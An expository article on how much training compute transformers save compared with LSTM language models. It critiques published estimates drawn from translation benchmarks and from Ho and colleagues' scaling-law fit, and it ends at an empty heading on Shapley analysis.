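# How much training compute the transformer saves over LSTM language models, and its share of algorithmic progress

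## What a compute-equivalent gain is, and how LSTMs and transformers differ

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. For most of the 2010s the strongest language models were recurrent neural networks, especially the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the transformer, a network without recurrence. Within a few years the transformer became the standard design for language models, including OpenAI's GPT series.

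Few researchers doubt that the transformer improved on the LSTM, but they disagree about how much. They usually express the gain as how many times more training compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer's performance. Published estimates range from about 7 to several thousand. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and the size of the transformer's gain determines how much of that progress came from this one change of architecture.

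### Loss, perplexity and the cost of training

Training a language model means running text through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers in its weight matrices, so that its predictions improve. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the old cabinet" and the next token is "are". If the model gives "are" a probability of 0.2, its error on this token is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, and if it gives only 0.02, the error is 3.91. The loss is the average of these errors over a long text, measured in nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 3.91 corresponds to a perplexity of 50, which is the uncertainty of choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

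Text is partly unpredictable, so even the best possible model would have some loss, called the irreducible loss, E. It depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, but should be the same for every model. Researchers can't observe E directly, so they infer it by fitting a curve to the losses of many models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use 1.9 nats for a large collection of web text and list earlier fits for similar data between 1.68 and 2.01. Some studies leave E out. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted curves that approach zero because they saw no sign that their models were nearing the irreducible loss, though they acknowledged that it must be above zero.

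The cost side is simpler. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and the usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. Kaplan and colleagues derive a shortcut for transformers. Each of the N parameters takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations to produce a prediction. Working backwards through the network, to find out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much again. That gives 6N operations per token, and for a training text of D tokens:

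C ≈ 6 × N × D

A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP to train. The shortcut leaves out the cost of comparing tokens with one another, which is small unless the text window is very long relative to the network's width. It also leaves out the table that links the vocabulary to the network's internal vectors, an omission that matters for small models. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 256, that table holds almost 13 million numbers. Gundlach and colleagues, whose models have 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, count operations with a software profiler instead.

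### How each network processes a sentence

An LSTM goes through the sentence about the keys one token at a time and carries two vectors of fixed length from each token to the next. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, write the update as follows, where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry:

c_t = r_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ z_t

s_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The vector c is the cell state, the network's memory. The network uses the current token and the previous output s to compute z, the candidate for new content, and three gates, r, i and o. Gate r sets how much of the old memory is kept, i how much new content is added, and o how much of the memory appears in the output. After "keys", some entries of c may encode that the subject is plural. The network has to preserve that information through four more updates, for "to", "the", "old" and "cabinet", to assign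 "are" a higher probability than "is". The length of c is fixed, so by the thousandth token a vector of the same length has to summarise everything that came before.

A transformer keeps the earlier tokens available. It computes three vectors from each token, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the token's own vector by three learned matrices. At "cabinet", the network takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token so far. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values using those weights. If the word "keys" gets a large weight, the information that the subject is plural reaches the prediction in one step, however many tokens lie between. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and both operations repeat over several layers. Because a weighted average ignores word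 order, Vaswani and colleagues add a position signal to each token.

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same data and found that the LSTMs predicted tokens early in a passage as well as the transformers did, but predicted later tokens less accurately.

Direct access requires a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the text length n. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that an attention layer takes on the order of n²·d operations, where d is the width of the network, and a recurrent layer takes on the order of n·d². Attention therefore takes fewer operations when n is smaller than d. For a 50-token sentence and their width of 512, attention takes about 1.3 million operations and a recurrent layer about 13 million. These figures ignore constant factors and the transformer's feed-forward part, which also takes on the order of n·d² operations, so the tenfold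 difference does not carry over to a whole model.

### Training on all positions at once

During training the entire text is available in advance, so a transformer can predict the next token at every position at once. It computes all the queries, keys and values in a few large matrix multiplications, and a triangular mask sets to zero every attention weight that would let a position use later tokens. The number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers and does not grow with the length of the text.

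An ordinary LSTM can't process the tokens of a passage in parallel, because its gates at token 500 depend on the output at token 499, which depends on the output at token 498, and so on. A passage of 1,024 tokens therefore takes 1,024 sequential steps, on hardware that is fast because it runs thousands of operations at once. A developer can still process many separate passages in parallel, but memory limits how many, and fewer fit as the passages get longer. The transformer loses this advantage when it generates text after training, because it too has to produce one token before starting the next.

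In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) loosen the restriction on the LSTM by treating the 1,024 steps as 1,024 equations to solve together. They guess all the states, replace the equations with a linear approximation, solve that in parallel and repeat. Three rounds were enough for their networks, and the best speed-up over the step-by-step calculation was 665-fold. To keep the algebra manageable, they had to simplify the LSTM so that each entry of its memory updates independently of the others. Their version with 6.8 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 9.16, against 9.55 for a transformer of about the same size.

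That result bears only weakly on the LSTMs that the transformer displaced, because the simplified cell replaces attention inside a modern transformer block that also has components from a newer recurrent design. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) reports that such solvers reproduce exactly what the recurrent network would have computed, so the network keeps any weaknesses it had. The LSTMs of the 2010s had to be trained sequentially.

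### The gain as an exchange rate

Most of the literature now compares LSTMs and transformers by compute-equivalent gain, a measure first developed for a different purpose. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to compare techniques that developers apply to a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Gains on different tests are not directly comparable, because ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a general-knowledge quiz are not the same improvement. The paper therefore converted each improvement into the extra training compute that would have been needed to achieve it without the technique.

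To measure a technique's compute-equivalent gain, one first trains a model without the technique on compute C, then trains another with the technique on the same C and records its better performance. One then estimates C′, the compute a model without the technique would need to match that performance. The gain is C′/C. Every model in the comparison has to make the best possible use of its compute, since otherwise part of the gain only reflects a badly tuned baseline.

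The idea of a compute-equivalent gain is older than the term. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, held performance fixed at the level of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and counted the operations that later networks needed to reach it. The count fell 44-fold in seven years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, describe one algorithm as twice as good as another if it gets the same result with half the compute.

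For architectures, the LSTM is the reference algorithm and the transformer is the technique. In an example with invented numbers, a transformer trained with 10^20 FLOP reaches a loss of 3.16. An LSTM trained with the same compute reaches 3.90, and it needs about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP to reach 3.16. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain is 3.2 × 10^22 divided by 10^20, or about 320.

Davidson and colleagues warn that a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute. Where they had to rely on other people's published results, they could often give only a lower bound on the gain. For example, if a small model with the technique beats a plain model trained on 20 times the compute, the gain is above 20 by an unknown amount.

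### What a count of operations leaves out

A compute-equivalent gain is a ratio of operation counts, so it leaves out the time the transformer saves by training on all positions at once. Suppose an LSTM and a transformer each need 10^20 FLOP to reach the same loss, on a chip that can perform 10^13 operations a second. The gain is 1. If the transformer keeps the chip fully busy, it finishes in about 116 days. If the LSTM keeps only a tenth of the chip busy because each step waits for the one before, it takes more than three years and, at a fixed rental price per hour, costs ten times as much.

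A laboratory choosing an architecture in 2018 probably cared more about time and money than about the number of operations, so a compute-equivalent gain understates what the transformer was worth to it. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that some advances cut time and energy without changing the number of operations. The ParaRNN method performs additional operations to finish sooner, so it looks worse when measured by operation count even though it is faster.

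Operations are still worth counting because time and cost depend on the chip, the software and the year. An estimate in hours from 2017 would mean little now. *A framework for measuring the training efficiency of a neural architecture* (2024) cites an earlier review that judged operations the fairest basis for comparing approaches, but it also reports that every available measure either misses part of what matters or varies with the hardware.

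### When the gain depends on the amount of compute

The invented transformer above had a gain of 316 at one particular budget. Whether the figure holds at other budgets depends on how fast each network improves. Across many orders of magnitude, the loss above the irreducible part falls roughly as a power of training compute:

loss − E = A·C^(−α)

A sets the height of the curve, and a larger scaling exponent α makes it fall faster. The LSTM has constants A_L and α_L, and the transformer has A_T and α_T. Both curves share E, so when their losses are equal, their right-hand sides are equal too.

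Suppose first that the LSTM's budget is C. The transformer needs some smaller amount, C_T, to match it:

A_T·C_T^(−α_T) = A_L·C^(−α_L)

Solving for C_T gives C_T = (A_T/A_L)^(1/α_T)·C^(α_L/α_T). The gain is C divided by C_T:

gain = (A_L/A_T)^(1/α_T)·C^(1−α_L/α_T)

Now let C be the transformer's budget and ask how much an LSTM would need. The same algebra, solved for the LSTM's compute and divided by C, gives:

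gain = (A_L/A_T)^(1/α_L)·C^(α_T/α_L−1)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero in both formulas, so the gain is (A_L/A_T)^(1/α) at every scale. This constant can be large even when the two curves look close together, because exponents for language models are small. With α = 0.1, an LSTM whose loss above the floor is 26% higher than the transformer's needs about ten times as much compute to match it, since 1.26^10 is about 10. A 1% error in measuring that loss changes the gain by about 10%, which is enough to explain some of the spread among published estimates.

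If the transformer has the larger exponent, as Gundlach and colleagues find, the gain grows without limit as compute increases, but the transformer is the worse network below the compute level where the two curves cross. If it had the smaller exponent, the gain would shrink as compute increases, and the LSTM would be the better network above the crossing. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls an advance compute-dependent when it helps little or even hurts at small scale and clearly helps only at large scale. The formulas also assume that both networks keep improving with compute. If the LSTM's loss stopped falling at some value, no amount of compute would bring it lower, and the gain at lower losses would have no finite value.

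The invented numbers come from two such curves, with α_L = 0.08, A_L = 79.5, α_T = 0.10, A_T = 126 and E = 1.9. The two formulas give the following gains:

| Budget C (FLOP) | Gain if C is the LSTM's budget | Gain if C is the transformer's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6 | 10 |
| 10^16 | 16 | 32 |
| 10^18 | 40 | 100 |
| 10^20 | 100 | 316 |
| 10^22 | 251 | 1,000 |

At 10^20 FLOP, the same two curves yield a gain of 100 or of 316, and both are correct. An LSTM with that budget reaches a loss of 3.90, which a transformer reaches with 10^18 FLOP, so the gain is 100. A transformer with that budget reaches a lower loss, 3.16, where the curves are farther apart and the gain is 316. Davidson and colleagues hold the new method's budget fixed. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function of the old method's budget, which gives the smaller number whenever the gain grows with scale. Two studies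 could therefore agree on every measurement and still publish gains that differ by a factor of three, because "at 10^20 FLOP" refers to the LSTM's budget in one and the transformer's in the other.

### Log shares

Gains from separate improvements multiply. If a new architecture makes training 10 times more efficient and all other improvements together make it 100 times more efficient, the total gain is 1,000 times. Ordinary fractions give no obvious way to divide this total, because 10 is 1% of 1,000 and 100 is 10%, which leaves most of it unassigned. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. In powers of ten, the architecture contributes 1 and the rest contributes 2, for a total of 3, so the architecture's log share is one third. The share is the same for any base of logarithm.

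A gain's log share depends on the total improvement it is measured against. A tenfold gain would be 23% of the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues' estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. The method also assumes that gains multiply, but in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, combined improvements achieved less than the product of their separate effects.

If the transformer's gain grows with compute, its share of algorithmic progress also changes with compute, even when nothing new is invented. Suppose everything other than the architecture contributes a constant factor of 10, and the transformer's gain is measured on the invented curves at a fixed LSTM budget. At 10^16 FLOP, the transformer's gain is 16 and its log share of the total is 55%. At 10^20 FLOP, its gain is 100 and its share is 67%.

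## Estimates from machine translation results

The transformer was introduced as a translation system, and the earliest estimates of its compute-equivalent gain come from translation. From 2014 on, researchers published scores on the WMT workshop's English-to-French and English-to-German tests, and many also reported their hardware and training time. An analyst can use these reports to estimate how much compute an older system used and how much a transformer needed to reach the same score, without training any models.

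The scores are in BLEU, which measures how much a system's word sequences overlap with a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of the systems pair an encoder, which reads the source sentence, with a decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time.

### The 61-fold and 9-fold gains

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown compared the transformer with two recurrent systems on the English-to-French test. One was Seq2Seq, the LSTM system that Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le presented in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014). Its training took about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP. The smaller of the two main transformers that Vaswani and colleagues trained, the base model, took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP for its whole run and matched Seq2Seq's score about 20% of the way through. The gain is therefore:

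4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) ≈ 61

The other system was GNMT, a larger recurrent network that Google described in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). It took 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. The big transformer, which took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP in full, matched it 68% of the way through:

1.4 × 10^20 / (0.68 × 2.3 × 10^19) ≈ 9

The written explanation of this second calculation attributes the 68% to the base transformer, which must be a mistake, because the base model finished training at 38.1 BLEU and never reached GNMT's 39.92. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public table of efficiency gains, lists the big model.

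Niki Parmar, a co-author of the transformer paper, supplied both percentages from the training curves. They do not appear in the paper itself, and Hernandez and Brown give them as approximate. The gain would be 81-fold if the base model had matched Seq2Seq at 15% of its run, and 48-fold at 25%.

### Why the baseline changes the answer

The two gains differ by a factor of seven because they are measured at different BLEU scores, 34.8 for Seq2Seq and 39.92 for GNMT. Between those scores, the transformer's compute rises about 24-fold, from 6.6 × 10^17 to 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, while that of the recurrent systems rises only 3.5-fold. Dividing 24 by 3.5 gives about 7.

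The recurrent systems performed so much better with so little extra compute because their designers had improved the architecture. Seq2Seq compressed the whole source sentence into a state of fixed size before it produced the first French word. GNMT had more layers and already used attention, which let its decoder look back at every token of the source. Vaswani and colleagues' contribution was a network that relied on attention alone. The figure of 61 therefore includes gains from several advances that recurrent networks had already adopted by 2016. It's a fair estimate of progress in translation between 2014 and 2017, but a poor estimate of the gain from replacing recurrence, for which GNMT is the better baseline.

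The Seq2Seq baseline, which OpenAI's tracking table labels an ensemble, also consists of five separately trained LSTMs that pool their predictions for each word. A single LSTM scored 30.59 BLEU, and the ensemble scored 34.81. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a survey of the compute behind well-known AI results, estimates that training one of the LSTMs took about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, so the calculation uses five times that, or 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP.

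Training the same network five times is probably not the best use of 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP. One larger LSTM might have reached 34.8 BLEU with less compute, in which case the true gain is below 61. After 6.6 × 10^17 FLOP, a twelfth of the compute used to train a single LSTM, the base transformer was already more than four points above that LSTM's score of 30.59. It must have passed 30.59 earlier, so 12 is only a lower bound on the gain at that score.

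### Inconsistent counts of operations

The compute figures are estimates, and the 61-fold gain combines two methods of estimating compute. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied training time by the number of chips and an assumed speed per chip. Their base model trained for 12 hours on eight chips at 9.5 trillion operations a second each, or 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. OpenAI also started from time and chips, but assumed that a chip does useful work at only about a third of its rated speed. On that assumption, one Seq2Seq LSTM trained for ten days on eight older chips used 8.1 × 10^18 FLOP. By the same method, OpenAI estimated 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP for the transformer, a third of Vaswani and colleagues' figure for their big model.

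A direct count supports the lower figures. The base transformer has 65 million parameters and trained for 100,000 steps, each with about 25,000 English tokens and 25,000 tokens of the target language. The encoder's parameters process only the English and the decoder's mostly the translation, so each parameter handles about 25,000 tokens per step. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the total training compute is about 1 × 10^18 FLOP, or 30% of the published 3.3 × 10^18.

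The 61-fold gain is a reduced compute figure divided by an unreduced one. If both were reduced by the same factor, the gain would be about 180-fold.

The 9-fold gain avoids this mismatch because both compute figures come from Vaswani and colleagues' paper, but it has the smaller problem that it may leave out part of GNMT's training. The paper's figure for GNMT, 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, is about six days of training at the speed they assumed for its 96 chips. OpenAI lists nine days for those chips, which would be 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP and a 13-fold gain. The extra three days may be the final stage of training, in which Google used reinforcement learning to raise the BLEU score directly. That stage lifted GNMT from 38.95 to 39.92, the score the transformer had to match.

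Another error works in the opposite direction and inflates the estimated savings. Both calculations count the compute for the older system's entire training run, but count the transformer's only until it matches the older system's result. Hernandez and Brown noticed this effect in their main result, on image recognition. Their baseline, AlexNet, came within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping it there would have cut their 44-fold gain to 30-fold. If Seq2Seq spent a similar share of its run on the last fraction of a point, the 61-fold estimate would fall to about 42-fold. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, and the 61-fold estimate is at least that uncertain.

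### The 20- to 50-fold estimate

Sanderson and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain at 20 to 50 times by comparing the training compute that Vaswani and colleagues had tabulated for their own models and for earlier systems. For the lower figure, they divided 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, which they describe as the training compute of the best English-to-French system other than the transformer, by the base transformer's 3.3 × 10^18, which gives 23. For the upper figure, they divided 1.2 × 10^21 by the big transformer's 2.3 × 10^19, which gives 52.

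The 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP figure is for training the English-to-German system, not the English-to-French version, which took 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. The mix-up has little effect on the estimate, since the base transformer did beat that system on German, by 27.3 BLEU to 26.36. But the comparison would fail on French, where the base transformer scored 38.1, lower than every older system in the table.

A more serious problem is that neither figure involves an LSTM. Both use the training compute of ConvS2S, the system in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017), which processes text with convolutions, filters that slide over a few neighbouring tokens at a time. For ConvS2S, both also use an ensemble of eight models, which took eight times the compute of a single model and scored 1.2 BLEU points higher on German and 0.8 higher on French. The table below repeats the division for GNMT, an LSTM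 system, and for single models as well as ensembles. The transformer is always a single model, the base version for German and the big one for French, and its compute is that of the full training run.

| Older system | German, single model | German, ensemble | French, single model | French, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (LSTM) | 7.0 | 55 | 6.1 | 48 |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 2.9 | 23 | 6.5 | 52 |

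The estimate depends far more on whether the older system was an ensemble than on whether it was recurrent. Sanderson and colleagues would have obtained nearly the same upper figure from an LSTM ensemble, but 6 or 7 from single LSTMs. The table's other single LSTM-based systems give between 4 and 6.

The single-model ratios are lower bounds, because the transformer scored higher than the systems it was compared with (2.7 points higher than GNMT on German, for example). The ensemble ratios are probably too high, for the same reason as with Seq2Seq. The gain over an LSTM that uses its training compute well is most likely a factor of between about 6 and 55, and the published scores can't narrow that range.

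The French ensemble ratios of 48 and 52 also depend on the big transformer's French score, which Vaswani and colleagues give as 41.8 in their abstract and table but as 41.0 in the text of their results. At 41.0, the transformer would fall just short of both ensembles, which scored 41.16 and 41.29, and the ratios would no longer compare systems of equal quality.

Sanderson and colleagues caution that their method ignores differences in training data. That matters less here than for the other techniques they assess, because the WMT tests come with a standard set of sentence pairs. They also tested other techniques on small models of their own, but didn't train an LSTM to compare with a transformer.

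### What translation scores can show about language models

These comparisons have advantages over small laboratory experiments. Strong teams built the best systems they could, using about 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP of training compute, which nobody would now use to train LSTMs for a controlled study. A baseline is also less likely to be unfairly weak if its designers worked hard to improve it than if a later researcher trained it in order to beat it.

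The teams put their effort into different things, so architecture was only one of the differences between their systems. Vaswani and colleagues used their own learning-rate schedule, averaged the last few saved versions of each model, and applied label smoothing, which trains a model to leave a little probability on every token. An LSTM could have used all three. The transformer system's compute-equivalent gain includes any gains from these techniques, and no published score separates them from the effect of attention.

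There is also no simple way to convert a gain at equal BLEU into a gain at equal loss, the measure scaling studies rely on, because BLEU can improve while loss gets worse. Label smoothing raised the base transformer's score on development data from 25.3 to 25.8 BLEU, but worsened its perplexity, which rises with loss, from 4.67 to 4.92.

Translation systems also work on shorter texts, usually one sentence at a time, whereas a language model may read a thousand tokens or more. Kaplan and colleagues' LSTMs fell behind only later in a passage, so a test on single sentences may understate the transformer's advantage in language modelling. However, recurrent translation systems such as GNMT already had access to the whole source sentence through attention. LSTM language models without attention lack this access to earlier text, so GNMT is a stronger baseline than the LSTMs in most later studies.

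Hernandez and Brown treat their figures as a few data points on a few tasks. They count only the compute used in the final training run, not in the experiments that led up to it. They also suspect that their method understates progress in general, because it measures progress only after some system has reached the target score and so misses the work that first made that score possible.

### The 60-fold figure credited to Ho and colleagues

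Gundlach and colleagues mistakenly write that Ho and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which makes the translation result appear to have a second source. Ho and colleagues quote Hernandez and Brown's figure of 61 to illustrate what a compute-equivalent gain means, but their own estimate, from a statistical analysis of published language models, has a median of 7.2.

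The mistake makes the published estimates seem to agree more than they do. Gundlach and colleagues cite the 60 together with Sanderson and colleagues' 20 to 50 to show that their own measurement, at 2017 levels of compute, is only slightly higher than earlier ones. Those two earlier figures are not independent, because both come from the same translation tests and use Vaswani and colleagues' estimates of the transformer's training compute. Neither compares a transformer with a single LSTM.

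Gundlach and colleagues also place the 20- to 50-fold gain at the wrong scale, around 10^19 FLOP, which is roughly what the transformers used. They define a gain by the older method's budget, and the ConvS2S ensembles used between 7.7 × 10^19 and 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. If the gain grows with compute, as they argue, the 20 to 50 should be compared with their curve at those larger budgets.

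## A statistical estimate from 231 published language models

A comparison of two translation systems depends heavily on which older system is the baseline. Ho and colleagues reduced this dependence by using published results for hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted one equation that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data, publication date and architecture, then calculated the transformer's compute-equivalent gain from that equation, without any new training runs. Their median estimate was 7.2 in a March 2024 preprint and 9.6 in the NeurIPS conference version later that year, both far below the 61 estimated from translation systems.

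### The models and the tests

Ho and colleagues searched 226 papers for models with a published perplexity on one of three text collections. The Penn Treebank is an older collection, mostly of newspaper articles. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 consist of Wikipedia articles and share a test set, but WikiText-103 has a much larger training set and vocabulary. The search found about 410 models, and for 231 of them Ho and colleagues had the perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training dataset size that the equation needs. The main analysis included at most three models from any one paper, so that no single paper could dominate the fit.

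The middle 80% of the models with known training compute used between 3.6 × 10^17 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, a much wider range than the translation systems cover. The collection also includes many LSTMs that strong teams had tuned for these same tests. However, because nobody designed the collection as an experiment, the models differ in dozens of ways besides architecture, and the equation can account for only a few of them.

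### A scaling law that improves every year

The equation starts from a scaling law that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to several hundred transformers:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The middle term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the last term is the error due to limited training text. Increasing only N or only D eventually stops helping, because the other term doesn't change.

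This law describes one fixed way of building and training a model. To let methods improve over time, Ho and colleagues borrowed a device from Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, who had used it to estimate that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image classification halves every nine months. They replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with the publication year Y, starting from a reference year Y0:

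N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y0))

If g_D is 0.7, for example, a model published one year later performs as if it had been trained on twice as much text. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute grows at a rate of g_N + g_D and doubles every ln 2/(g_N + g_D) years.

g_D is the yearly fall in the data term divided by the exponent b, both of which come from the fit. In the NeurIPS version, their central values are 0.038 and 0.030. A fall of 0.038 means that the data term shrinks by about 3.7% a year if the dataset stays the same size. Because b is so small, a developer would need 3.5 times as much text to get the same reduction from data alone, so one year of progress counts as a 3.5-fold increase in data. The corresponding rate for parameters is close to zero. Together the two rates give a doubling time of 6.6 months, near the published median of 6.1.

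Almost all the measured progress therefore comes from dividing a small yearly improvement by a very small exponent. If the true exponent were larger, the same improvement would correspond to much less compute.

Ho and colleagues tried 15 versions of the equation, each at several settings, for about 90 combinations. To compare them, they left out one language model at a time, fitted the equation to the rest and predicted the omitted model's loss. The version they chose has separate constants A and B for each of the three tests but uses the same exponents and yearly rates for all three. It also sets E to zero, because the data were too noisy to estimate the floor.

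The headline estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance has halved about every eight months. The chosen version gives a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.3 to 11.3, and pooling the estimates from the different versions gives 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5. In the preprint, the corresponding medians were 8.4 and 7.8 months. Ho and colleagues attribute the change to corrected errors in the data and a different way of pooling the versions.

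The estimate also depends on the definition of D. Here D is the size of the dataset, although some teams trained on a small dataset hundreds of times over. Counting every token processed instead shortens the median doubling time from 6.1 months to 3.0.

### From eight months to 22,000-fold

The widely quoted figure of 22,000 is an extrapolation. The nine years from 2014 to 2023 contain 14.4 periods of 7.5 months, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. Ho and colleagues chose 2014 because the earliest model in their data with known training compute is from that year. Gundlach and colleagues give the same figure for 2012 to 2023.

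Because the doubling time is in an exponent, small changes to it change the estimated gain greatly. Over nine years, the gain would be about 210,000-fold at a doubling time of 6.1 months and 7,400-fold at 8.4 months. The slow end of the pooled interval, 22.5 months, implies a 28-fold gain, and the fast end implies a gain of more than 10^19, which is implausible.

Ho and colleagues compare the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms with the growth in physical compute, which they put at about a million-fold, citing an estimate that training budgets double roughly every six months. Together, the two give a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute, which grows with better hardware and more spending, accounts for 58% of that increase and algorithms for 42%. The million is rough, since nine years of six-month doublings give only 262,000, while their chart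 of the period shows 17 million. Across that range, physical compute's share runs from 56% to 62%.

The paper acknowledges that no comparison in its dataset shows a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one. One reason is that nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute for a later model to match it with 22,000 times less. The paper adds that some methods help only at large scale, and that older networks such as LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scale. It therefore rejects the inference that a tiny model with every modern technique could match a much larger old one.

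They also measured gains directly, by finding later models that matched a particular earlier one and comparing the training compute. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, halved every 11.7 months, and the compute needed to match ALiBi, a later transformer, halved every 16.6 months. At those rates, the compute needed would fall by a factor of between 90 and 600 over nine years. The comparisons begin in 2019, so they leave out the switch to the transformer, and the rate varies with the model chosen as the reference. In the preprint, the same method gave halving times of 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 14.9 months for Megatron-LM.

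### The transformer term

To isolate the effect of the architecture, Ho and colleagues added a single factor between 0 and 1 to the equation, which multiplies the predicted loss of every transformer. The fit uses 103 transformers and 127 other models. The others are mostly recurrent networks, including LSTMs and simpler ones, but some are newer designs such as state space models. The result is therefore the transformer's gain over a mixed group that includes models weaker than a good LSTM and probably some stronger ones.

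In the NeurIPS version, a transformer's loss is 5.4% lower than that of another network with the same number of parameters (N), amount of data (D) and publication date. To convert this into compute, Ho and colleagues predict the loss of a transformer and a non-transformer with identical N and D, then reduce the transformer's N and D until its loss is as high as the other network's. The compute-equivalent gain is the original 6ND divided by the reduced 6ND. Their main figure assumes 10^25 FLOP of training compute, typical of the largest models in 2024. A footnote gives the gain at 10^22 FLOP.

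| | March 2024 preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in loss | 4.6% (95% interval 3.0–7.0) | 5.4% (90% interval 3.8–6.9) |
| Gain at 10^25 FLOP | 7.2 (95% interval 3.3–45.7) | 9.6 (90% interval 4.3–34.5) |
| Gain at 10^22 FLOP | 6.6 (95% interval 3.2–28.2) | 8.4 (90% interval 4.2–19.5) |
| Log share of algorithmic progress | 20% | 23% |

The intervals in the right-hand column are narrower partly because they are 90% intervals instead of 95%. The conclusion of the NeurIPS version still gives the preprint's range, 3 to 46, so both sets of numbers circulate.

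The gain at 10^22 FLOP is better supported than the gain at 10^25 FLOP, because only about a tenth of the models with known compute used more than 10^22 FLOP. No LSTM has been trained with close to 10^25 FLOP, and at that scale the equation extrapolates by a factor of a thousand.

The gain barely changes between 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP because the equation gives transformers and other networks the same exponents. Ho and colleagues also tested a version of the core equation in which transformers have their own exponents. They write that their chosen version predicted the left-out models better, but their table lists a lower error for separate exponents (0.0438) than for the chosen version (0.0468). The difference is too small to prove that the exponents differ, but the small, steady gain is an assumption of the method, and the data did not favour it.

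The yearly trend may also absorb some of the transformer's effect, because all the models from before 2017 are non-transformers. If so, the estimate of 9.6 is too low. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate of progress to change at the start of a given year, the doubling time was much shorter from 2017 onward, while other years made little difference. They also tried to measure progress among non-transformers alone, but the result was too imprecise to show how fast the old architectures were improving. The 90% interval for the doubling time ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months.

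Epoch AI, the research organisation where most of the authors worked, says the statistical model cannot reliably estimate the effect of specific innovations. The results support this, because although most versions of the equation give a gain close to the main one, three give notably larger gains.

### The 20% and 23% shares

Ho and colleagues round total algorithmic progress to a factor of 20,000. On a log scale, the transformer's share in the NeurIPS version is therefore ln 9.6 / ln 20,000, or 23%. In the preprint it is 20%. The transformer's gain equals about two years of progress at the average rate. Even if the total of 20,000 were exact, the 90% interval for the gain would give shares between 15% and 36%. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the share at 72% from their own experiments.

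The share of 23% combines numbers from two inconsistent fits. The 9.6 comes from the equation with a transformer term, while the total of 20,000 comes from doubling times estimated without one. The equation with the transformer term has its own yearly rates, and its central values imply that everything else improved with a doubling time of about 3.4 months. That would make the transformer's share much smaller than 23%, though these central values are too noisy to rely on.

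Ho and colleagues think the share may be too low for a different reason. If the transformer made it worthwhile to spend far more on compute, some of the improvement that the equation assigns to scale happened only because of the architecture.

### How the Shapley analysis divides the credit

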